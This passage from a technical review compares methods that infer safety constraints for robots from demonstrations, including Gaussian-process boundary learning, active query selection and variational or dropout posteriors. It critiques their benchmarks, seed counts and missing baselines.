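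This problem is less serious for choosing a query than for learning from its answer. An improbable answer contributes little to the expected information gain, so a rough estimate of its effect is enough. The problem can matter more for the value of information, because a rare answer may bring a large gain. With those 1,000 samples, the estimated value of asking about a would have a standard error of about 22%. Once the real answer arrives, the learner can run a new chain, starting from the surviving sets if there are any. The learner then runs a chain only for each answer it receives, not for every answer it considers when choosing a query.

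### A Gaussian process in place of boxes

Sampling constraint sets is impractical in continuous spaces, and the box-shaped obstacles of the earlier KKT method fit many real objects badly. *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Wang and Berenson, 2021) replaces the boxes with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions whose values at any finite list of points are jointly Gaussian. The Gaussian process models an unknown function g that is at most 0 where the robot is allowed to be and positive elsewhere.

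Demonstrations contain no measurements of g, so the method derives them from the assumption that each demonstration is locally optimal:

1. For each time step, a linear program checks whether the known costs, dynamics and control limits can explain the path by themselves. If they can't, the robot must be touching the unknown boundary, so g is 0 there. Chou and colleagues call this a tight point.
2. Another program finds the direction in which g increases at each tight point. The length of this gradient remains unknown, but the direction determines how the boundary is oriented.
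3. The method keeps the points where that direction is unique and fits the Gaussian process to their values and gradients. A penalty discourages functions that mark demonstrated states as unsafe.

For data at locations X with observations Y, the posterior at a new point z is

mean = k(z, X) [k(X, X) + σ²I]⁻¹ Y

variance = k(z, z) − k(z, X) [k(X, X) + σ²I]⁻¹ k(X, z)

Here k measures how strongly the values at two points are related, and σ² is the noise variance. The learner needs no forward solves to compute either quantity. The posterior variance doesn't contain Y, so if k stays the same, the learner can calculate before anyone supplies the demonstration how much a tight point at a given location would reduce the uncertainty. With constraint sets, the learner has to consider each possible answer separately.

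Chou and colleagues compared the learned constraint with the true one and with a union of boxes. "False safe" means that the method marks a forbidden state as allowed, and "false unsafe" means that it marks an allowed state as forbidden. The buffered version accepts only states where the mean plus two standard deviations is at most 0.

| Task | Demonstrations | False safe / false unsafe, mean only | False safe / false unsafe, buffered | False safe / false unsafe, boxes |
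|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiping a cup | 4 | 0.004% / 0.02% | 0% / 3.5% | 22.6% / 5.3% |
| Car on hilly terrain | 9 | 1.7% / 0.4% | 0.07% / 64.8% | 5.9% / 0.1% |
| Quadrotor, two boxes | 24 | 3.2% / 1.6% | 0.19% / 86.6% | 0% / 0% |
| Quadrotor, tree | 25 | 0.6% / 0.7% | 0.004% / 31.4% | 14.9% / 0.2% |
| Robot arm | 50 | 1.4% / 0.7% | 0.01% / 70.6% | 17.2% / 0.8% |

The posterior mean is accurate even with few demonstrations. A neural network trained on the same data, roughly a hundred tight points, did much worse. The box representation did better only where the true obstacle was two boxes and the learner was given that information.

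The buffer almost eliminates the dangerous errors but has a false-unsafe rate of 65% for the car, with most of the false-unsafe errors far from the demonstrations. The planner uses the uncertainty less crudely, by computing the joint probability that all the points on a candidate path are safe. Planning took an average of 90 seconds to 3 minutes for the car, the tree and the arm. Even so, Chou and colleagues say that the robot needs tight points throughout the space, or its plans will stay needlessly close to the training data.

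### How GP-ACL chooses a start and a goal

Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, choose the demonstrations that supply those tight points. Their method, GP-ACL, is to their knowledge the first active method for inferring constraints over continuous states. It chooses a start and a goal for which the shortest safe path is likely to touch the boundary at an uncertain point. It can't prescribe which point the expert should touch, because a demonstration that touches the boundary on purpose wouldn't be optimal.

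In each round, GP-ACL fits the Gaussian process and draws several plausible constraint functions from it. On the boundary of each sampled function, it finds the point where the posterior variance is largest. It must then place a start and a goal around that point, and the best placement depends on the obstacle's shape.

If the obstacle bulges outwards, GP-ACL uses a plane parallel to the surface and slightly inside the obstacle. It finds the direction in which the obstacle extends furthest within that plane, then places the start and the goal on opposite sides, as close as possible while still outside the sampled obstacle. The obstacle blocks the straight line between them, so an expert who minimises path length should follow the surface. If the boundary curves inwards, GP-ACL instead places the start and the goal along a line perpendicular to the surface. Because the true shape is unknown,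 GP-ACL requests demonstrations for both placements.

The start and the goal must also have a minimum posterior probability of being safe. Qiu and colleagues set this minimum to 0.55 for most endpoints, but to only 0.3 for one end of the perpendicular placement. Such low thresholds allow queries near unknown boundaries, but with a real expert, some of the requested starts might be inside an obstacle.

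The baseline chooses starts and goals at random. The table shows the share of test points each method misclassified. A double integrator is a point mass whose acceleration the controller sets.

| System and obstacle | Random queries | GP-ACL |
|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, first curved obstacle | 2.12% | 0.04% |
| Unicycle, second | 0.88% | 0% |
| Unicycle, third | 5.08% | 0.44% |
| Quadcopter, hourglass | 5.77% | 0.81% |
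| 3D double integrator, three ellipsoids | 2.76% | 0.86% |
| 2D double integrator, first curved obstacle | 1.00% | 0.48% |
| 2D double integrator, second | 1.32% | 0.40% |
| 2D double integrator, third | 3.48% | 0.44% |
| 2D double integrator, rectangle | 3.08% | 2.38% |

GP-ACL made fewer errors in every case. The gain on the rectangle was small, probably because a Gaussian process with a smooth kernel k fits sharp corners badly however well the learner chooses its data. Qiu and colleagues also tested a seven-joint robot arm, simulated and real, and found the same advantage in pictures of the learned constraint. They give no accuracy figures for the arm because it is hard to sample a seven-dimensional space adequately.

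The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from using uncertainty to choose the demonstrations. Many random pairs of starts and goals have a clear line between them, so the demonstration touches no constraint and supplies no tight point. A better baseline would pick boundary points at random and place the start and goal around them as GP-ACL does. If this baseline did nearly as well as GP-ACL, the posterior variance would be adding little.

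### What the Gaussian process costs

The computation needed to invert the matrix in the formulas grows with the cube of the matrix's size. In three dimensions, each tight point supplies one value and three gradient components, so 100 points give a 400 by 400 matrix, which takes about 21 million multiplications to invert. With ten times as many points, the inversion takes a thousand times as much computation.

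Training repeats this calculation while it adjusts k. At 100 million multiplications a second, 600 training steps take about two minutes with 100 tight points and 36 hours with 1,000. A graphics processor would be much faster, but the time would still grow at the same rate with the number of tight points. Chou and colleagues warn that this scaling may make high-dimensional constraints harder to learn, and suggest approximate Gaussian processes as a remedy.

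Good queries partly offset the cubic growth in computation, because halving the tight points needed for a given accuracy cuts the computation for each inversion to an eighth. Qiu and colleagues report no running times, so it isn't clear how long GP-ACL takes to choose a query.

### Are there already enough demonstrations?

CA-ICRL, the method with a quantile constraint, helps the user decide whether to collect more demonstrations. The user sets a confidence level and a minimum reward. If the learned policy earns less than that minimum, the user collects more demonstrations and trains again, because scarce data lead to a strict constraint, which lowers the reward.

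Subramanian and colleagues tested this on the Walker robot at 80% confidence. They raised the required reward from 1,000 to 2,000 in steps of 200 and looked for the smallest number of demonstrations that reached each level. As expected, reaching a higher reward took more demonstrations.

However, a low reward can have causes other than a shortage of demonstrations. The true constraint may make a reward of 2,000 impossible to earn safely, however much data there is, or the training run may have failed. A learned constraint that is too loose is more dangerous, because it makes a high reward easier to earn and could therefore pass the test.

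The test also doesn't show which demonstrations to collect. In the three-route example, the user would learn only that more runs are needed, and most of those would again take route B. Each round also requires training a new policy and constraint. In Subramanian and colleagues' complexity formula, training time is proportional to the number of demonstrations, so training with 100, then 200, then 300 takes six times as long in total as training with the first 100 alone.

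### Exploring an unknown environment

All these queries reduce uncertainty about the constraint when the learner already knows the environment or has a simulator of it. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) studies a learner that doesn't know where its actions lead and has to explore to find out. It observes the expert's choice of action in each state it visits, so its query is the choice of where to go next.

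The learner estimates, instead of a posterior, the set of cost functions that explain the expert with as few violations as possible. An action that the expert avoids must violate the constraint if taking it would yield more reward than following the expert. Otherwise, these cost functions allow it.

The possible error in a state-action pair's estimated cost shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of times the pair has been sampled. Yue and colleagues' first algorithm, BEAR, uses this error bound as a reward and plans a policy to maximize its total, which leads it to sample pairs whose costs are uncertain. Their other algorithm, PCSE, does the same but considers only policies that might still be optimal, given their estimated costs and rewards.

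Ignoring logarithms and constants, BEAR needs at most about

σ² S A / ((1 − γ)² ε²)

samples, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, γ is the discount factor and ε is the allowed error in the expected total cost. The factor σ is

σ = γ C_max (R_max (3 + γ)/d + 1 − γ) / (1 − γ)²

where C_max and R_max are the largest cost and reward, and d is the smallest non-zero difference in return between an action and the expert's policy. (If σ is below √2 C_max, the bound uses that value instead.)

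For PCSE, the bound is the smaller of BEAR's and

σ² (6ε′ + b)² S A / (m² ε²)

where ε′ is the error in the previous round, b is the permitted expected cost and m is the smallest cost difference between actions. PCSE's guarantee therefore improves on BEAR's only when (6ε′ + b)/m is below 1/(1 − γ).

The bounds show that halving the error takes four times as many samples, but they are too large to use for planning how many to collect. With 100 states, four actions, γ = 0.9, costs and rewards of at most 1, d = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, BEAR's formula gives about 5 × 10^13 samples.

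In practice, the algorithms need far fewer samples. Yue and colleagues compared them with four other exploration strategies, including random and maximum-entropy exploration, in four grid worlds where actions failed 5% of the time. PCSE needed the fewest samples and reached similar final performance. It also worked in a maze with continuous states.

On two of the grids, the inferred constraints never fully matched the true ones, because some true constraints had no effect on the expert's best behaviour. Cell c is such a case. Exploring the environment can show the learner what an action would have earned, but it still needs a different task, or a direct question, to find out about c.

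### The expert's time

Little is known about how much effort these queries take. Qiu and colleagues used an optimiser as the demonstrator in their simulations and did not test human demonstrators. Yue and colleagues assume that the expert's action is available in every state the learner visits. If a person had to supply it, even an exploration run of 1,000 steps could mean asking them 1,000 questions.

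A query is worthwhile only if its value of information exceeds the expert's time and effort, measured in the same units. Watching the expert do the closed-route task is worth 2.14 for a single trip, or 214 if the agent will make 100 such trips. Asking about c directly is worth only 0.11 less per trip and would usually take a person less time.

Direct questions work only if the expert can answer them, though, and many rules are hard to put into words. Sorting recorded runs into groups is a possible compromise. The thesis *Constraint Inference in Control and Reinforcement Learning* describes ranking groups of demonstrations as simpler and more realistic than comparing every pair. With 100 good and 100 bad runs, a person makes 200 judgements instead of up to 19,900 comparisons, but still has to watch every run.

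On a small grid, ten seconds of computation is worthwhile if it avoids even one unnecessary demonstration. But CA-ICRL's robot experiments took 80 hours on average. In that time, a person could record 2,400 demonstrations if each took two minutes. With such a slow method, it may be better to collect a varied batch of tasks at the start, including some with the usual route closed, than to retrain after every answer.

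## Does keeping a posterior give better results than a good point estimate?

In the three-route example, an agent that plans with the posterior never does worse on average than one that trusts a single estimate, because the probabilities are exact. On a simulated robot, researchers can only approximate the probabilities, and they need experiments to find out whether the approximation still helps. Most of the evidence concerns VICRL, which fits a Beta distribution for every state-action pair, and UAICRL, which uses dropout. None of the comparisons on simulated robots include BICRL, whose samples converge to the true posterior.

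### Five robots and a highway

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark to test VICRL against methods without a posterior. HalfCheetah, Ant and Walker are robots that may not move more than 3 units behind the origin, although HalfCheetah moves backwards more easily than forwards. Swimmer may not move more than 0.5 units forwards. In Biased Pendulum, a cart balances a pole and receives up to ten times as much reward per step on the left, but it may not go further left than −0.015. The highway simulator replays recorded German traffic in 3,041 scenarios and limits either the car's speed or its distance from other cars.

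Every true constraint is a single threshold on one feature, but the learner doesn't know which feature. The demonstrations come from an agent trained with the true constraint.

The benchmark includes three baselines. MECL is the maximum-entropy point estimate that Malik, Anwar and colleagues introduced in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021). BC2L trains a classifier to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's own and uses it as the constraint. GACL trains a similar classifier but adds the logarithm of its output to the reward, so behaviour unlike the expert's carries a large penalty. All four methods use the same settings and need about the same computation per run.

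Each cell in the table gives the share of runs that violate the true constraint, then the reward collected without a violation:

| Task | VICRL | MECL | BC2L | GACL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0%, 3,806 | 40%, 3,025 | 47%, 870 | 0%, 3,478 |
| Ant | 2%, 13,670 | 0%, 8,546 | 0%, 11,956 | 0%, 7,214 |
| Biased Pendulum | 39%, 6.6 | 73%, 1.0 | 58%, 5.7 | 100%, 0.9 |
| Walker | 7%, 93 | 19%, 127 | 0%, 49 | 0%, 28 |
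| Swimmer | 59%, 191 | 88%, 64 | 84%, 142 | 42%, 578 |
| Highway, speed | 24%, −0.9 | 31%, 1.0 | 33%, −0.3 | 14%, −19.1 |
| Highway, distance | 31%, 4.6 | 41%, 2.2 | 33%, 3.8 | 19%, −17.0 |

Averaged over the seven tasks, the violation rates are 23% for VICRL, 25% for GACL, 36% for BC2L and 42% for MECL. GACL's low rate is misleading, since on the highway its car often leaves the road and collects very little reward. The fairest comparison is between VICRL and MECL, because they use the same likelihood and policy optimiser. VICRL has fewer violations than MECL on six of the seven tasks and higher rewards on five.

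This result favours VICRL, but it doesn't show that uncertainty is the cause. VICRL also replaces MECL's penalty on strict constraints with a KL term, and the two penalties may lead to different levels of strictness. A stricter MECL might have had fewer violations too. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to vary the strictness of both methods and compare their rewards at equal violation rates.

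### Five seeds are not many

Liu and colleagues averaged their results over five training runs for each robot and three for each highway task. They report MECL's violation rate on HalfCheetah as 0.40 ± 0.24 and call the second number a standard deviation. But 0.24 is 0.4 × 0.6, the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with a probability of 0.4, whose standard deviation would be 0.49. The ± figures for all the robots' violation rates match this variance formula to within 0.03, so they add almost no information to the averages and may not measure the spread across training runs.

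The significance tests compare 100 test runs of one trained policy with 100 of another, then average the p-values over the seeds. This can show that two particular policies differ, but not that the two methods would differ again after retraining.

For example, MECL's 40% violation rate on HalfCheetah could come from two of its five trained policies always violating the constraint and the other three never violating it. If VICRL and MECL were equally prone to such failures, and exactly two of their ten policies failed, both would be MECL policies 22% of the time.

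The rewards also vary a lot. On the highway task with a distance limit, VICRL earned 4.6 ± 11.7 and BC2L earned 3.8 ± 11.3. The benchmark nevertheless lists this difference as statistically significant.

### Bad experts and noisy robots

Liu and colleagues then made 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations violate the constraint. All the methods got worse, GACL and BC2L most of all. MECL, the point estimate, was the most robust, although its performance also dropped sharply at 80%. VICRL's likelihood has no term for an expert who breaks the rules, and inferring a distribution over constraints can't make up for that. BICRL's finite penalty is designed for this case, so it would have been interesting to include in the comparison.

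Adding random noise to the robots' movements did little harm until its standard deviation reached about 0.1. Moderate noise even reduced violations for MECL and BC2L, apparently because it made the learned constraints stricter.

Xu and Liu focused their tests on noise and deliberately limited the number of demonstrations, using only ten for HalfCheetah. Their results at a noise standard deviation of 0.1, averaged over four seeds, are below in the same format. The last row is an average over three 7 by 7 grid worlds in which a random action replaces the agent's choice 1% of the time.

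| Task | UAICRL | VICRL | MECL | BC2L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 7%, 1,714 | 57%, 615 | 67%, 343 | 69%, 333 |
| Ant | 42%, 1,314 | 37%, 642 | 52%, 965 | 31%, 595 |
| Walker | 0%, 400 | 0%, 92 | 0%, 167 | 0%, 222 |
| Swimmer | 86%, 177 | 88%, 106 | 90%, 91 | 89%, 92 |
| Biased Pendulum | 52%, 0.26 | 91%, 0.14 | 93%, 0.14 | 91%, 0.16 |
| Grid worlds | 19%, 0.56 | 38%, 0.30 | 50%, 0.27 | 37%, 0.43 |

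VICRL's advantage has mostly disappeared. It still has fewer violations than MECL on four of the robots, but the differences are small compared with the reported spread, and MECL gets more reward on Ant and Walker. On the grids, BC2L has about as many violations as VICRL and gets more reward.

UAICRL clearly outperforms the other methods on HalfCheetah and the grids, and it earns the highest average reward on every robot. But it differs from the baselines in several ways, including a policy optimiser that limits the worst outcomes of random movements. An agent could also use this optimiser with a single estimated constraint. Xu and Liu's optimiser coped better than a standard one with the noise on HalfCheetah when both were given the true constraint, so part of UAICRL's advantage does not come from representing uncertainty about constraints.

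They also tested UAICRL without its generated trajectories. The full version did significantly better on HalfCheetah, Ant and Walker, and about the same on Swimmer and Biased Pendulum. They think this is because a fixed number of demonstrations covers less of the space when a robot has more joints, which leaves more for the generated data to fill in. This comparison is the paper's best evidence that dealing with epistemic uncertainty helps. But they didn't test a version with the generated trajectories and without dropout, so the benefit could come entirely from the extra training data.

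Swimmer is a poor test of constraint inference because, according to Xu and Liu, noise makes it hard to control safely even for an agent that knows the true constraint. Liu and colleagues make a similar point about their whole benchmark, where the policy optimiser can fail to satisfy a constraint that the learner has inferred correctly. A violation rate therefore measures constraint inference and policy optimisation together.

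### A simpler point estimate

VICRL and UAICRL make the point estimate more complex, but other work has simplified it. MECL solves three nested problems, searching for a cost function c, a multiplier λ that makes the cost strong enough to keep the policy within its limit, and the policy itself. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) proves that the multiplier is unnecessary if every positive multiple of a candidate cost function is also a candidate. A cost of 1 with a multiplier of 5 has the same effect as a cost of 5, so the learner can search over costs alone. The problem then becomes ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with a known reward minus an unknown cost.

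A feasibility function with values between 0 and 1 doesn't meet this condition, because its cost can never exceed 1. Hugessen and colleagues therefore use a network with an unbounded output. They made three practical changes to the basic method:

- a penalty keeps the cost near zero wherever the expert went;
- separate networks estimate future rewards and future costs;
- the last layer of some networks is periodically reset, so that early training has less influence on the final policy.

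They ran both versions on the benchmark's five robots, with five seeds each. The basic version had a significantly lower violation rate than MECL on three of four summary statistics, and its rewards were generally higher. With the three changes, the method's rewards were significantly higher on all four statistics, and its violation rate was still significantly lower on three. Most of the improvement came from the penalty on costs in the expert's states. The only setting they tuned for each robot was the learning rate of the cost function.

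They also used the HalfCheetah demonstrations with 20%, 50% and 80% violations. Both their method and MECL had violation rates near zero, and theirs earned more reward, though the difference was significant only at 20%. These results use the interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarter of the scores. This is a sensible way to compare typical rewards, but it is a strange way to judge safety because if one of five trained policies violated the constraint in every run, its scores would be left out.

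Hugessen and colleagues left VICRL out because they did not consider Bayesian inference. VICRL did better than MECL in one set of experiments, and a simpler point estimate did better than MECL in another, so we don't know which of the two is better. Combining the published numbers wouldn't settle this, because the simpler method used a different policy optimiser (SAC instead of PPO). Hugessen and colleagues also tried MECL with SAC and got poor results, so the optimiser alone may not explain the gain. They acknowledge that their results vary a lot between seeds and don't prove that the simpler approach is always better.

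### What happens to the constraint in a new task?

Representing a constraint as a penalty in the reward can fail to enforce it in a new task. In the earlier example, a penalty of 1.5 kept the agent off the direct path only until the detour's reward fell.

Hugessen and colleagues answer that the learned cost can still serve as a constraint in the new task, with a new multiplier. Suppose the agent has to keep its expected cost below 0.1. The direct path has a learned cost of 1.5, so the agent can take it in fewer than one run in 15, however low the detour's reward is. This is close to the ban the expert followed.

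The limit of 0.1 is a choice, though, because the method determines the cost only up to a multiplicative constant. The limit also works only if the learned cost is small wherever the agent is allowed to go. The penalty ensures this in states that the expert visited, but the network could still give a harmless new detour a cost of 0.2. Then no combination of the two paths would meet the limit. Unlike a single cost function, a posterior could in principle show that the 0.2 is a guess. The main experiments don't test this, because they train and evaluate on the same tasks.

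### Human demonstrations in 2026

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) reports a more recent test with people as the experts. They steered simulated robots with a keyboard to record 40 demonstrations for each of four tasks. The robot has to reach a target among obstacles in the Goal task, stay inside a boundary in Circle, and also interact with objects in Button and Push.

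Their own method, SafeQIL, infers no constraint and has no posterior. It trains a network to estimate the probability φ that a state resembles the demonstrated ones. In familiar states, the agent learns from the ordinary reward. In unfamiliar ones, it receives the penalty log φ, which is −0.7 for φ = 0.5 and −4.6 for φ = 0.01. A further term discourages it from valuing an unfamiliar state more highly than a similar demonstrated state. (The published formula picks the demonstrated state with the lowest cosine similarity, which would be the least similar one. This is presumably a slip.)

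The table gives the average safety cost, then the reward, over three seeds. For MECL, it shows the results from whichever of two settings had the lower safety cost. The imitation method is SAC-GAIL, which rewards the agent only for resembling the demonstrations.

| Task | SafeQIL | VICRL | MECL | Imitation | No constraint | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 34, 5.3 | 63, 21.9 | 43, −0.5 | 45, 7.2 | 49, 27.5 | 0, 11.4 |
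| Circle | 29, 27.1 | 5, 26.3 | 34, 8.2 | 34, 11.9 | 392, 58.8 | 0, 24.3 |
| Button | 70, −3.8 | 35, −14.1 | 146, −15.8 | 98, 0.1 | 299, 19.5 | 0, 14.1 |
| Push | 57, −0.6 | 56, −9.1 | 179, 1.2 | 88, 0.8 | 245, 1.5 | 0, 7.5 |

On Circle, VICRL has by far the lowest cost of any learned policy and a slightly higher reward than the human. Circle is the task most like those in VICRL's own benchmark, since its only constraint is a boundary. On Goal, VICRL has a higher cost than an agent trained without any constraint, so what it learned there was of little use. On Button and Push, it keeps the cost fairly low but fails at the task.

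VICRL has a much lower cost than MECL on three of the four tasks. This agrees with the original benchmark and is reasonable evidence that VICRL is the safer of the two. SafeQIL has a lower cost than MECL on all four tasks. Compared with VICRL, it does better on Goal, worse on Circle and Button, and equally well on Push. SafeQIL keeps no distribution over constraints, so a method can get similar safety without one.

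The differences are again uncertain, since VICRL's cost on Push was 56 ± 71 and SafeQIL's on Button was 70 ± 73. To treat the baselines fairly, Papadopoulos and Vouros tried nine published settings for VICRL and three for MECL on Goal, then tuned one coefficient for each task. Still, no learned policy came close to the human demonstrators, who completed every task at zero cost.

### Why these tests can't show much

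All these experiments evaluate the agent on the task that the expert demonstrated. In the three-route example, route B is open in that task. If the penalty for entering a forbidden cell is more than about 1.02, agents using the posterior, the estimate {a} and the estimate {a, c} all take B. They get the same score, even though the probabilities they assign to c being forbidden are 0.59, 0 and 1 respectively.

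The scores can differ once B closes, because the agent that trusts {a} then treats route C as safe. To separate the posterior from {a, c} as well, stopping has to carry a large penalty. A benchmark meant to reward good uncertainty estimates needs tasks like this, with some demonstrated routes blocked and a meaningful penalty for doing nothing. It could also let the agent ask the expert a question for a fixed penalty, which none of the comparisons above allows.

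A test can also score the beliefs directly with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability that a cell is forbidden and the truth (1 if forbidden, 0 if free). Lower is better. For cell c after three demonstrations, the expected score is 0.24 for the posterior, 0.41 for an estimate that c is certainly forbidden, and 0.59 for one that it is certainly free. Always answering 0.5 would score 0.25, so most of the posterior's benefit here comes from not being overconfident.

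Neither Liu and colleagues nor Xu and Liu report a calibration measure, although both groups set the true constraints themselves and so could have scored the beliefs against them.

### The missing baseline

The obvious alternative to an approximate posterior is an ensemble, where several point estimates are trained and the differences between their predictions are used as a measure of uncertainty. Xu and Liu mention ensembles as a common tool in reinforcement learning but don't compare UAICRL with one. Liu and colleagues had already trained five copies of MECL on every robot to average the results. They could have combined the five constraint functions without further training and checked whether their predictions differed where they were wrong.

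An ensemble takes more computation than a single VICRL run, so a fair test would give both the same number of hours. CA-ICRL, the method with a user-chosen confidence level, took about 80 hours on the robots. In that time, MECL could run 20 to 40 times at the speeds reported for the benchmark, ignoring differences in hardware.

A naive ensemble would probably fail. In the three-route example, maximum likelihood gives {a, c} every time, so all the members agree that c is forbidden. Training each member on a random sample of the demonstrations wouldn't make them disagree, because all the demonstrations are the same. They would disagree if each maximised the average log-likelihood per demonstration minus its own penalty α for each constraint. Forbidding c as well as a raises that average by about 0.13, so with α drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.25, about half the members would forbid c, which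 is close to the exact probability of 0.59. But about half would still forbid c after 30 demonstrations, when the exact probability is 0.98. A benchmark that varies the number of demonstrations would reveal this weakness, and might reveal the same one in VICRL, whose published formula doesn't make its distributions narrower when demonstrations repeat.

### Larger systems or more repetitions

The largest system in these comparisons is Ant, with 113 numbers describing its state and eight controlling its movements. The highway task uses 76 for state and two for control. Recent work is similar in scale; Zhang and colleagues, for example, use a quadcopter and Swimmer. None of these experiments involves a language model.

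Experiments on the existing systems already need far more repetitions than anyone has run, although larger systems would make the results more relevant. If each trained policy either always or never violates the constraint, an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 20% and 40% requires about 80 training runs per method at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference between 20% and 30% requires about 290. At three hours per run, these would take 10 and 36 days on one machine for each method on each robot.

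Grid worlds are a better place to start. On a 7 by 7 grid with eight moves, a BICRL chain of 10,000 samples would take about four seconds at the speed assumed earlier. A researcher could draw 1,000 random constraint maps, generate demonstrations for each and sample every posterior in a little over an hour on one processor. They could then run VICRL, dropout and an ensemble on the same maps and compare the results with the sampled posteriors, which would be close to the correct ones. They could also close some routes after training and record the Brier score for every cell.
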